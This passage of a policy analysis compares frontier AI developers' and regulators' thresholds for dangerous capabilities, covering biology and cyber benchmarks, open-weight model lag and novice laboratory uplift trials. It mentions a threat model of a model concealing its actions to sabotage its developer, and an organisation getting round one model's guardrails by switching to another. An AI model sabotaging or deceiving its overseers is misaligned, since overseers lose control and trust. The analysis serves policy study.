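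Some of OpenAI's new rules resemble the EU's general parity test. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involve models "of Sol capability or higher". GPT-5.6 Sol serves as the reference model, as GPT-4o does in the method that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed. OpenAI uses this general capability threshold for a safeguard it wants on all its strongest models, but it began the stricter monitoring of Astra because of one named danger.

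Thresholds may also become less important. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that risks are under control, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework for it. Under such a rule, developers would have to make the argument for every frontier run, and tests for named dangers would be part of the evidence.

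### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) relies more on arguments than on fixed requirements. It has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use such weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second concerns new weapons and far more capable users.

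For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic introduced this separation when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on requests and answers, checks on trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls. It recommends that each developer in the industry make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using that developer's products or stealing its models.

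The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendation for the industry is wider for new weapons. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to the threat early. Its industry recommendation would probably mean security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to withstand very capable attackers. Anthropic is therefore not committed to the level of security it thinks the danger calls for, even if a model crosses this threshold.

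The third threshold covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and depends partly on how people use a model. A model reaches it when people rely heavily on the model, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and conceal what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model that is below the threshold as a public chatbot might cross it once an AI company lets it help train its successor. Developers therefore cannot determine whether a model has reached the threshold by testing the model alone. For the same reason, OpenAI reviews a model again when staff start using it outside isolation.

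The fourth threshold concerns automated research and development. In principle it covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The alternative condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for an effective gain of 3 × 3, or 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81 times, so progress has doubled when one year brings an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one.

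The doubling must be relative to both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of it and that progress will accelerate further. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. Anthropic (2026) explained in its version history that readers could have taken the original wording to mean twice the output of researchers, which need not double the rate of progress. The July revision addressed a case in which other sources of progress run out and AI tools exactly offset the loss. Progress would be much faster than without AI, but the threshold would not apply because progress would not be accelerating. Anthropic admits that it has been hard to make the threshold measurable.

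OpenAI uses nearly the same name for a different threshold. Anthropic's condition might be met if AI progress ran at twice its former rate for a year. OpenAI's Critical level would require five times the 2024 rate, unless the model already counted as a superhuman researcher.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though the company had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview three months earlier because of its hacking skills. The policy lets Anthropic take precautions that the thresholds don't require. This flexibility was useful with Mythos, but it also means that readers could not have used the thresholds to predict the most prominent restriction Anthropic has placed on a model.

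Anthropic has also moved away from naming its tests in advance. The first version of its policy specified evaluations, but in October 2024 the company replaced them with a duty to show that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. The new rule is stricter when results are unclear, since the company has to show that the model is below the threshold instead of waiting for a test to show that it is above. The current version does not say in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which mitigations will then be necessary. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

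Instead of fixed tests, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and some internal ones, and must address whether they have crossed a threshold and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. A public model significantly more capable than those already analysed needs a separate analysis on release. Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. A trust that helps oversee the company can ask for a review at other times.

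### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, calls its thresholds critical capability levels, meaning levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The September 2025 version sets levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Of the risks specified in the EU's Code, harmful manipulation is the only one for which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set a threshold.

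Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a capability level. This margin leaves some time to prepare and allows for abilities the testers failed to bring out. Stein-Perlman criticised OpenAI's framework for lacking such a margin. When a model reaches a level, Google DeepMind considers protecting the weights against theft separately from safeguards for users, because a thief could run a stolen model without any filters.

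Meta's framework of February 2025 begins with catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the steps an attacker would have to take. A model is at the critical level if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario, so a model that offers help people can already get elsewhere would not qualify. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria.

Under Microsoft's framework, from the same month, the company first runs benchmarks of general skills such as reasoning and software engineering. It examines a model more closely if the results suggest that the model might have dangerous capabilities. This reduces specialist testing, but it could miss a narrow model that is dangerous in only one field. Amazon's framework is simpler, with one critical threshold for each of three dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research.

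In August 2025 xAI instead set a limit based on refusals, under which a model should answer fewer than one in 20 harmful requests in tests. Anyone can check a test result against this number, which isn't true of most frameworks' thresholds. But it measures how often a model refuses, not what it could do if it complied, so a very dangerous model with good filters would pass. By contrast, safeguards made no difference to whether Biden's order covered a model.

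In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with two lines for each danger. A yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and a red line marks a risk that developers should not accept. The lines resemble OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds, but the red line is a limit on risk, whereas OpenAI allows a model above Critical once it considers the safeguards sufficient.

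### Biological weapons under six definitions

All these frameworks name biological weapons in some form, but the wording of the rules set out so far shows that their thresholds for this danger have little in common.

| Rule | Whose ability | Compared with what | For which agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
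| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model itself when connected to equipment | No baseline given | Highly dangerous new threats; also regulated biological ones if the model works alone |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | No baseline given | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities | Having to recruit one of a few hundred top specialists, with AI no better than in 2023 | New weapons whose effects could equal or exceed those of COVID-19 |
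| Biden's order | Non-experts | No baseline given | CBRN weapons |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone | Information publicly accessible from sources other than foundation models | CBRN weapons |

Suppose a model enables one in twenty biology graduates to grow a known, deadly bacterium but can't help them turn it into something that spreads through the air. OpenAI's High level concerns creating a threat, so the model would probably reach it, if one in twenty is enough. The model might stay below Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which requires help with deploying a weapon as well as with creating or obtaining it. SB 53 covers expert-level assistance with either creating or releasing a weapon. The same laboratory result could therefore lead to new safeguards at one company and none at the other, even if both read their own rules correctly.

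A second model might be useless to novices but able to do the work of a leading weapons scientist. It could cross Anthropic's threshold for new weapons without crossing the one for known weapons. It would also need different safeguards, because a team with millions of dollars can spend months looking for a jailbreak or pay someone to steal the weights.

The baseline matters most once dangerous help is widely available. If a free model released in 2025 already gives novices most of the assistance in question, a new model with the same ability adds almost nothing to what they can do today. An uplift study that let the comparison group use the free model would therefore find little effect. If the comparison group had only the tools of 2021, the study would find as much uplift as if the free model did not exist. OpenAI's fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as other companies release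 stronger models, but it can also require safeguards that no longer prevent much harm. California's exclusion has a similar effect, because it disregards what people can learn from other foundation models.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a High, Critical or equivalent threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, although SB 53 and the EU's Code cover both kinds of weapon. A company that followed only its own thresholds would therefore miss part of what the law requires it to assess. OpenAI addresses its legal duties in the Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic also uses separate documents where a statute such as SB 53 defines catastrophic risk differently from the company's own policy.

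## Does general capability track dangerous capability?

The developers' frameworks test each danger separately, while the EU's parity test relies on a ranking by general ability. If dangerous skills rise with general ones, the ranking is enough, because the leading models will also be the most dangerous. If they do not, the EU will miss some dangerous models and impose duties on the providers of some harmless ones.

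For a scope test, general capability has to track dangerous capability near the cut-off. A study that compares very weak models with very strong ones may find a close link between the two but still be little help in judging two models released a few months apart.

### Hazard benchmarks and general scores

The most direct evidence comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The paper gave 26 chat models a general capability score based on twelve benchmarks, using the kind of principal component analysis that Hobbhahn and colleagues later proposed for the EU. It then calculated the Spearman correlation between these scores and the models' results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. This correlation is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

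| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

(The paper reports these figures as negatives because it scores models lower for knowing more.) For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two US college admission tests. A model's general capability ranking therefore predicted its hazardous knowledge as well as one of these mathematics scores predicts the other, and slightly better for biology and cybersecurity. Training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the models, predicted it equally well, which supports the EU's presumption for models of that period.

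But the sample ran from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and a general score of −7.56 to Mixtral 8x22B, with a score of 4.85. Almost any test of knowledge would separate models that far apart. And the benchmark measures only what a model knows, while carrying out an attack takes more than knowledge.

Later research has tested skills closer to practical work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested whether models could diagnose faults in biology laboratory protocols. Strong models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were right more than half the time. However, the study's measure of general capability included other biology tests, so part of the link between general capability and protocol scores is a link between two measures of biology ability. Models that reason at length also often did better on the protocols than standard models with similar general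 capability scores.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores. The study concerns economic benchmarks, so it supports summarising general ability in one number but not using that number to infer how dangerous a model is.

AI models' cyber and general software skills are also improving at similar rates. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need for them. The length of task that leading models could complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Using METR's data, the institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software work. The similarity suggests that the two skills have something in common, but it does not show that the same models lead in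 both.

The nonprofit SecureBio combines several tests relevant to biological misuse into one index. According to its *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, scores have clearly risen over successive generations of models, although some newer models score lower than their predecessors because they refuse risky questions. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biology filters off, and they scored at or near the top on its tests of expert knowledge. A leading general model was therefore also a leading biology model, which fits the parity test's assumption.

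### Where the link weakens

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested several models on general and dangerous skills at the same time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the following results, as percentages. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight Chinese model, and the other three are closed American models.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
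|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known browser flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview scored 1.5 points apart on the science questions, a difference that changes the EU's parity score by about 0.05 under the trial formula. But Mythos Preview scored 2.7 times as high as GLM-5.2 at building attacks. A regulator who relied on the science questions would have had almost no warning of that gap.

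PortBench, a general software test that involves no hacking, ranks the four models in the same order as ExploitBench. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but part of the apparent gap between general and dangerous capability probably comes from using general tests that are too easy. Harder general tests would not remove the gap completely, since GPT-5.5 nearly matches Mythos Preview on PortBench but trails it by 16.5 points on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 also beats Mythos Preview on the hacking puzzles, so even the choice of hacking test can change which model appears more dangerous.

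In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. This jump would not have made a parity test fail, because Mythos Preview was also among the most capable models in general. A parity test fails only when the jump happens in a model below the cut-off.

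In biology the link is harder to establish. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the help models give is uneven and depends on the stage of the work. Newer models are also not always more dangerous. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in capabilities relevant to biological risk.

Two studies that report low correlations may have limited relevance here. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety, but it measured whether models choose to use dangerous tools, not how well they can use them. *FUSE* (2026) compared twelve models' knowledge of chemistry and biology with the potential severity of harm from their answers. The correlation was 0.469, but the confidence interval ran from −0.217 to 0.852, which is compatible with anything from a weak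 negative to a strong positive link. The knowledge score also covers only those two subjects, so it does not measure general ability.

Twelve models is a very small sample, and small samples can mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which became 0.02 when the study had eighteen. Ren and colleagues' figures are much higher and come from a larger sample, so the link they found is unlikely to be due to chance. But they measured it across the whole field in 2024, and the CAISI results suggest that it is considerably weaker among the leading models of 2026.

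### Specialised biological models

Some biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The University of Washington's RFdiffusion3, released in December 2025, designs proteins at the level of individual atoms. It is open-source and about ten times faster than its predecessor, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). Researchers can use such tools to develop medicines, but SecureBio lists protein redesign among the tasks that could help someone misuse biology.

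Training these models can take far less compute than the EU's presumption requires. Ren and colleagues estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the units of data a model processes. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion letters of genetic code would need 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^23, operations. That is about one eightieth of the EU threshold, but just above the 10^23 threshold that Biden's order set for biological models.

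A lower compute threshold would not necessarily bring such a model into the EU's systemic-risk class, because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. A tool that only designs proteins is probably too narrow to count as one. The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, but they must also be general-purpose. It would have a somewhat better argument for a model that combines several functions, as RFdiffusion3 does, but those functions would still all belong to one field. A language model with extra training in biology is more likely to qualify, since it can usually still write, translate and program.

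The omission may be less serious than it sounds, because a model that outputs protein structures is little use to someone who cannot interpret them, order the materials and do the laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore bases its risk tiers on who can get access to a model and how serious the consequences could be, as well as on what the model can do. But a skilled user could benefit a great deal, and a general-purpose AI agent might operate the tool for someone less skilled. If the agent's model is in the EU's class, its provider has to assess that risk, but the provider of the biological tool does not.

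A developer can choose to include specialized biology and chemistry models in its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework that provides for testing both language models and models trained on DNA, proteins and chemical molecules.

### Distilled models and models tuned for hacking

Distillation mainly undermines the compute presumption. A small model that has learned most of a large model's general ability will still do well on general benchmarks, so a regulator who measured parity directly could still identify it. In 2025, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier made a similar point in Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, accepting that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute and saying that benchmarks and other indicators should supplement the threshold.

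The parity definition itself fails only if a small model acquires a dangerous skill without the general ability that usually accompanies it. Some evidence suggests that distillation tends to do the opposite, producing general ability without the dangerous skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found this Chinese model significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives figures for a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

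The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this gap with a US official's allegation that Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, distilled an Anthropic model. If the allegation is true, Kimi may have gained much of the Anthropic model's general ability but less of its skill at long attacks. This evidence is only circumstantial, because other differences in training could also explain the gap.

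Finding a flaw may take a much smaller model than exploiting it. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. An attacker would still need to turn the flaw into a working attack, the step at which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best recent example of what can be achieved by post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of data. The company said in August 2026 that the model used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training (noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the announcement). According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% a month earlier. Even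 if differences in test set-up account for some of that rise, it is very large for a model built on the same base.

GLM-5.3 also scored slightly above Mythos 5 on another hacking benchmark, CyberGym, but Epoch AI suspects it is essentially saturated. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* describes the model's progress as confined to a narrower set of capabilities, not a general overtaking of the American leaders. Still, the model is not a clear example of dangerous capability without general capability, because its cyber skills may have come with better programming ability. Z.ai described those skills as emergent and also reported a 50% gain on its own coding benchmark.

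Developers can also make a model less dangerous than its general capability would suggest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing attack code, malware and practical hacking guidance from a model's training data. In tests, the model was competent at standard attacks but could not carry out difficult intrusions from beginning to end.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is another way to test the link. If hacking skill followed general skill exactly, open models would be equally far behind in both. In the two most recent estimates, the cyber lag is about twice the general lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open model was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a general lag of 93 days, or about three months,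 on 3 December.

This suggests that a general ranking overstates how dangerous open models are in cyberspace. But Epoch AI's estimate is for GLM-5.3, while Raschka's is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a different company's model whose weights came out only in November. Other estimates, which use different methods, show no consistent pattern.

| Who measured | General lag | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 4 months (May 2026) | 6–7 months (October 2026) |
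| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Not measured |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, GLM-5.2 | Not measured | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on simulated networks |

CAISI's comparison is the most useful because the same testers measured one model's general capability and cyber skill. They found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to a model from December 2025 and similar in cyber skill to one from February 2026. It therefore lagged less in cyber skill than overall, the reverse of what the autumn figures suggest. Kimi K3 may fit the autumn pattern better. Raschka found it 95 days behind on general benchmarks when its weights were released, but it did poorly in the simulated attack. The relation between general and cyber skill seems to depend on how a company trained its model.

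Several features of the methods can move a lag by months:

- Choice of benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on a commercial general index, compared with CAISI's six. Developers may also have trained on public questions. *How far behind are open models?* found a general lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.
- Length of task. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lag was longer on simulated networks, where a model must keep an attack going over many steps. The institute considers this weaker evidence than its 70 short tasks because it has few such networks.
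- Choice of closed models. Raschka counts only publicly available ones and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.
- Date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. The lag grew to 93 days simply because 29 more days passed.

When progress comes in jumps, a small difference in score can also become a large difference in months. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in February and its successor scores 80 in April. An open model released in August would be six months behind if it scored 49, but four months behind if it scored 51. Cyber skill jumped in April 2026, so small differences in score may explain part of the disagreement.

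The lag is useful for estimating how soon a capability will become available without a developer's controls. But the evidence is too mixed to use the difference between six to seven months and three months as a measure of how far dangerous capability differs from general capability.

### A fixed danger and a moving frontier

Even if general and dangerous capability were perfectly correlated, the EU's test would have another problem. Its threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, but the ability needed for a particular attack does not rise with it. A model that could help with a weapon last year may fall below the threshold this year and still give the same help.

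A model's capabilities can still do real damage after newer models surpass it. Lawfare cites research on one hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Newer models had clearly overtaken both by December 2026, but that did not make the techniques useless.

For now, the compute presumption limits the problem. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP stays above the threshold when a better one appears, so last year's leading model normally remains in the EU's systemic-risk class. It could leave if the Commission raised the threshold or replaced the presumption with a regularly updated benchmark score. A provider can also argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, and might cite stronger models already on sale.

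New models that catch up with old leaders are harder to deal with. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If one of them matches last year's leader but was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, it may never enter the EU's systemic-risk class. The extra duties that applied when one closely watched company had a capability would then not apply once anyone could download it.

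Hazard-specific rules can also use a baseline that changes over time. The Beam report rates a model's cyber risk as "Limited" if the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. As those models improve, a new model can be better at hacking than its predecessors and still get the same rating. OpenAI avoids this in biology by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

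Supporters of a moving reference can reply that protection also improves. Once a company repairs a flaw, last year's model can no longer exploit it there. The UK institute describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best models can act first. Epoch AI counted 262% more serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations in May 2026 than in the 2025 baseline, which suggests that defenders were finding many flaws to repair, though higher spending may explain much of the rise. Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after American models' guardrails blocked the work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

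The reply is persuasive only where people install the protection. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used published Firefox security fixes, which revealed where the flaws were, to build working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000.

Biological defences depend on vaccines, hospitals and trained staff, which do not automatically improve when a new language model comes out. SecureBio considers biological risks offence-dominant, meaning that attackers have the advantage. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring a society's resilience directly. Its example for Australia includes a survey in which only two of six Queensland hospitals had held chemical or biological training in the past year. Evidence of this kind could justify relaxing duties for an older model, but the release of a more capable model alone could not.

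### Four invented models under four tests

Suppose four companies, each with revenue above $500 million, develop the models below. Suppose also that the NSA has set its classified threshold at the ability to carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended network.

- The new leader is a general model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It can carry out such attacks and gives novices meaningful help with a known pathogen.
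- Last year's leader, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, gives the same help with the pathogen but cannot complete the attacks. Its general score is now below the EU's reference model.
- The biology model is the one from the calculation above, with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. It works only with genetic sequences and can help an expert design a highly dangerous new virus.
- The distilled cyber model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, including the generation of its training data. It is mediocre at most tasks but can carry out the attacks.

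For the last column, each company uses OpenAI's 2025 thresholds and rules on which models they cover.

| Model | EU | California | Executive Order 14409 | Developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New leader | In the class by compute and by parity | Covered | Covered | High for biology and cyber |
| Last year's leader | Presumed in by compute, but below parity | Covered | Not covered | High for biology |
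| Biology model | Probably not a general-purpose model | Not covered | Not covered | Fits the Critical description, but probably outside the framework |
| Distilled cyber model | Outside unless the Commission designates it | Not covered | Covered by the order's text | Fits the High description, but may be outside the framework |

Under the executive order, a developer can decline to submit a "covered" model, so the designation has limited effect. The distilled model might also be excluded in practice, because the unpublished framework reportedly covers only models with state-of-the-art capabilities and leaves out open models.

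If the company with the biology model first asks whether the model is at the frontier, thresholds for named dangers do not help. Of the rules described so far, only Biden's order had a compute threshold that would have required a report on this model. New York's original RAISE Act might have covered the distilled model if it was distilled from a frontier model and cost more than $5 million in compute.

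If the EU replaced its compute presumption with a parity score, last year's leader would leave the systemic-risk class even though it could still help a novice with the pathogen. California's law would still cover it, because its compute threshold does not move with the frontier. If instead the new leader's developer removed both dangerous skills, the EU and California would still cover the model, but the executive order would not, and the model would no longer reach the developer's thresholds.

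The four cases are not equally likely. The moving reference is certain to be a problem for any pure parity test, because every leading model is eventually overtaken. Specialised biological models already exist, although their danger depends heavily on the user. The distilled cyber model is the most speculative case, since Kimi K3's results suggest that a model can come close to the frontier in general ability and still be much weaker at sustained attacks.

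## Can a dangerous capability be measured well enough to carry a duty?

A trigger based on a dangerous capability is only as reliable as the test for that capability. The four invented models came with a list of what each could do, but in practice someone has to find this out, often in the days or weeks between the end of training and the planned release.

### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest method. A model answers perhaps several hundred questions on a subject such as virology. Software can mark the answers, so testers can easily rerun the questions on each new version. The score measures how well the model answers the questions, but not whether a person could use the answers.

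In an agent test, the model carries out a task itself. To test cyber skills, evaluators often build a small network with weaknesses and hide short pieces of text, known as flags, that only a successful intruder can read. Finding a flag is evidence of skill that is hard to dispute. But the result depends on the tools and time the model gets, and the simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one.

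In expert red-teaming, specialists test a model, for example by trying to extract forbidden advice or by judging whether its advice would work. They can notice dangers that nobody thought to put in a question set. Their findings depend on who they are and how much time they have, so another team may not reach the same result.

In a controlled uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how many succeed. Most weapons thresholds concern the help a model gives people, and this method comes closest to measuring that. It is also the slowest, and its result applies to the people the researchers recruited and the models available at the time.

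The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a method between the first two, in which a model writes a complete laboratory protocol and graders score it out of ten. A score below five means at least one essential component is missing. The institute then carried out selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores reflected what works in practice.

### Question sets in biology

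Testers usually compare a model's score with experts' scores on the same questions. On the institute's biology questions, people with PhDs scored 38%. Models passed that mark in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored roughly 61%, about 60% higher than the PhDs' score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports four question sets that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model has reached its High level in biology. In three of them, the score to beat is roughly that of an expert who does better than 80% of the others. In the fourth, which covers tacit knowledge (know-how that people normally pick up by doing the work), it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

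| Question set | Mark to beat | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal does not show whether the model knew the answer. The company counts refusals as correct to get an upper limit on what the model can do. On the tacit-knowledge set, this choice alone moves Astra's score from well below the mark to well above it.

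OpenAI thinks that two of the four sets may be saturated and is considering retiring them. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Luca Righetti, who worked on the largest laboratory trial so far, explained in a commentary for METR (2026) that companies could once help rule out a risk by showing that a model did worse than experts. Now that models beat experts on most of these sets, a high score neither rules out the risk nor proves that a novice could make anything.

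Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave the questions to people. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using several models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly took one long coding task each, either with models or with the internet alone. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four sets with expert scores.

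The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting as much help from the models as they could have. The study is good evidence that models help novices answer hard biology questions, but all the work took place on a screen, so it is only indirect evidence about whether models help novices grow a virus.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do the physical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. Half could use the internet, and the rest could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody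 taught them any techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Together, the tasks modelled reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

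The models may still have helped, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with a model to the rate without one ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, that range allows for anything from under 2% to about 17% succeeding with one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

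Outside forecasters had also overestimated the novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They forecast 12% without models and 27% with them.

The smaller measures suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

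Participants' habits and the models' mistakes help to explain why models with high test scores helped participants so little. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not spot the errors. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

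Models seem to help more with planning than with bench work. The UK institute found that non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). It also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it gives no success rates.

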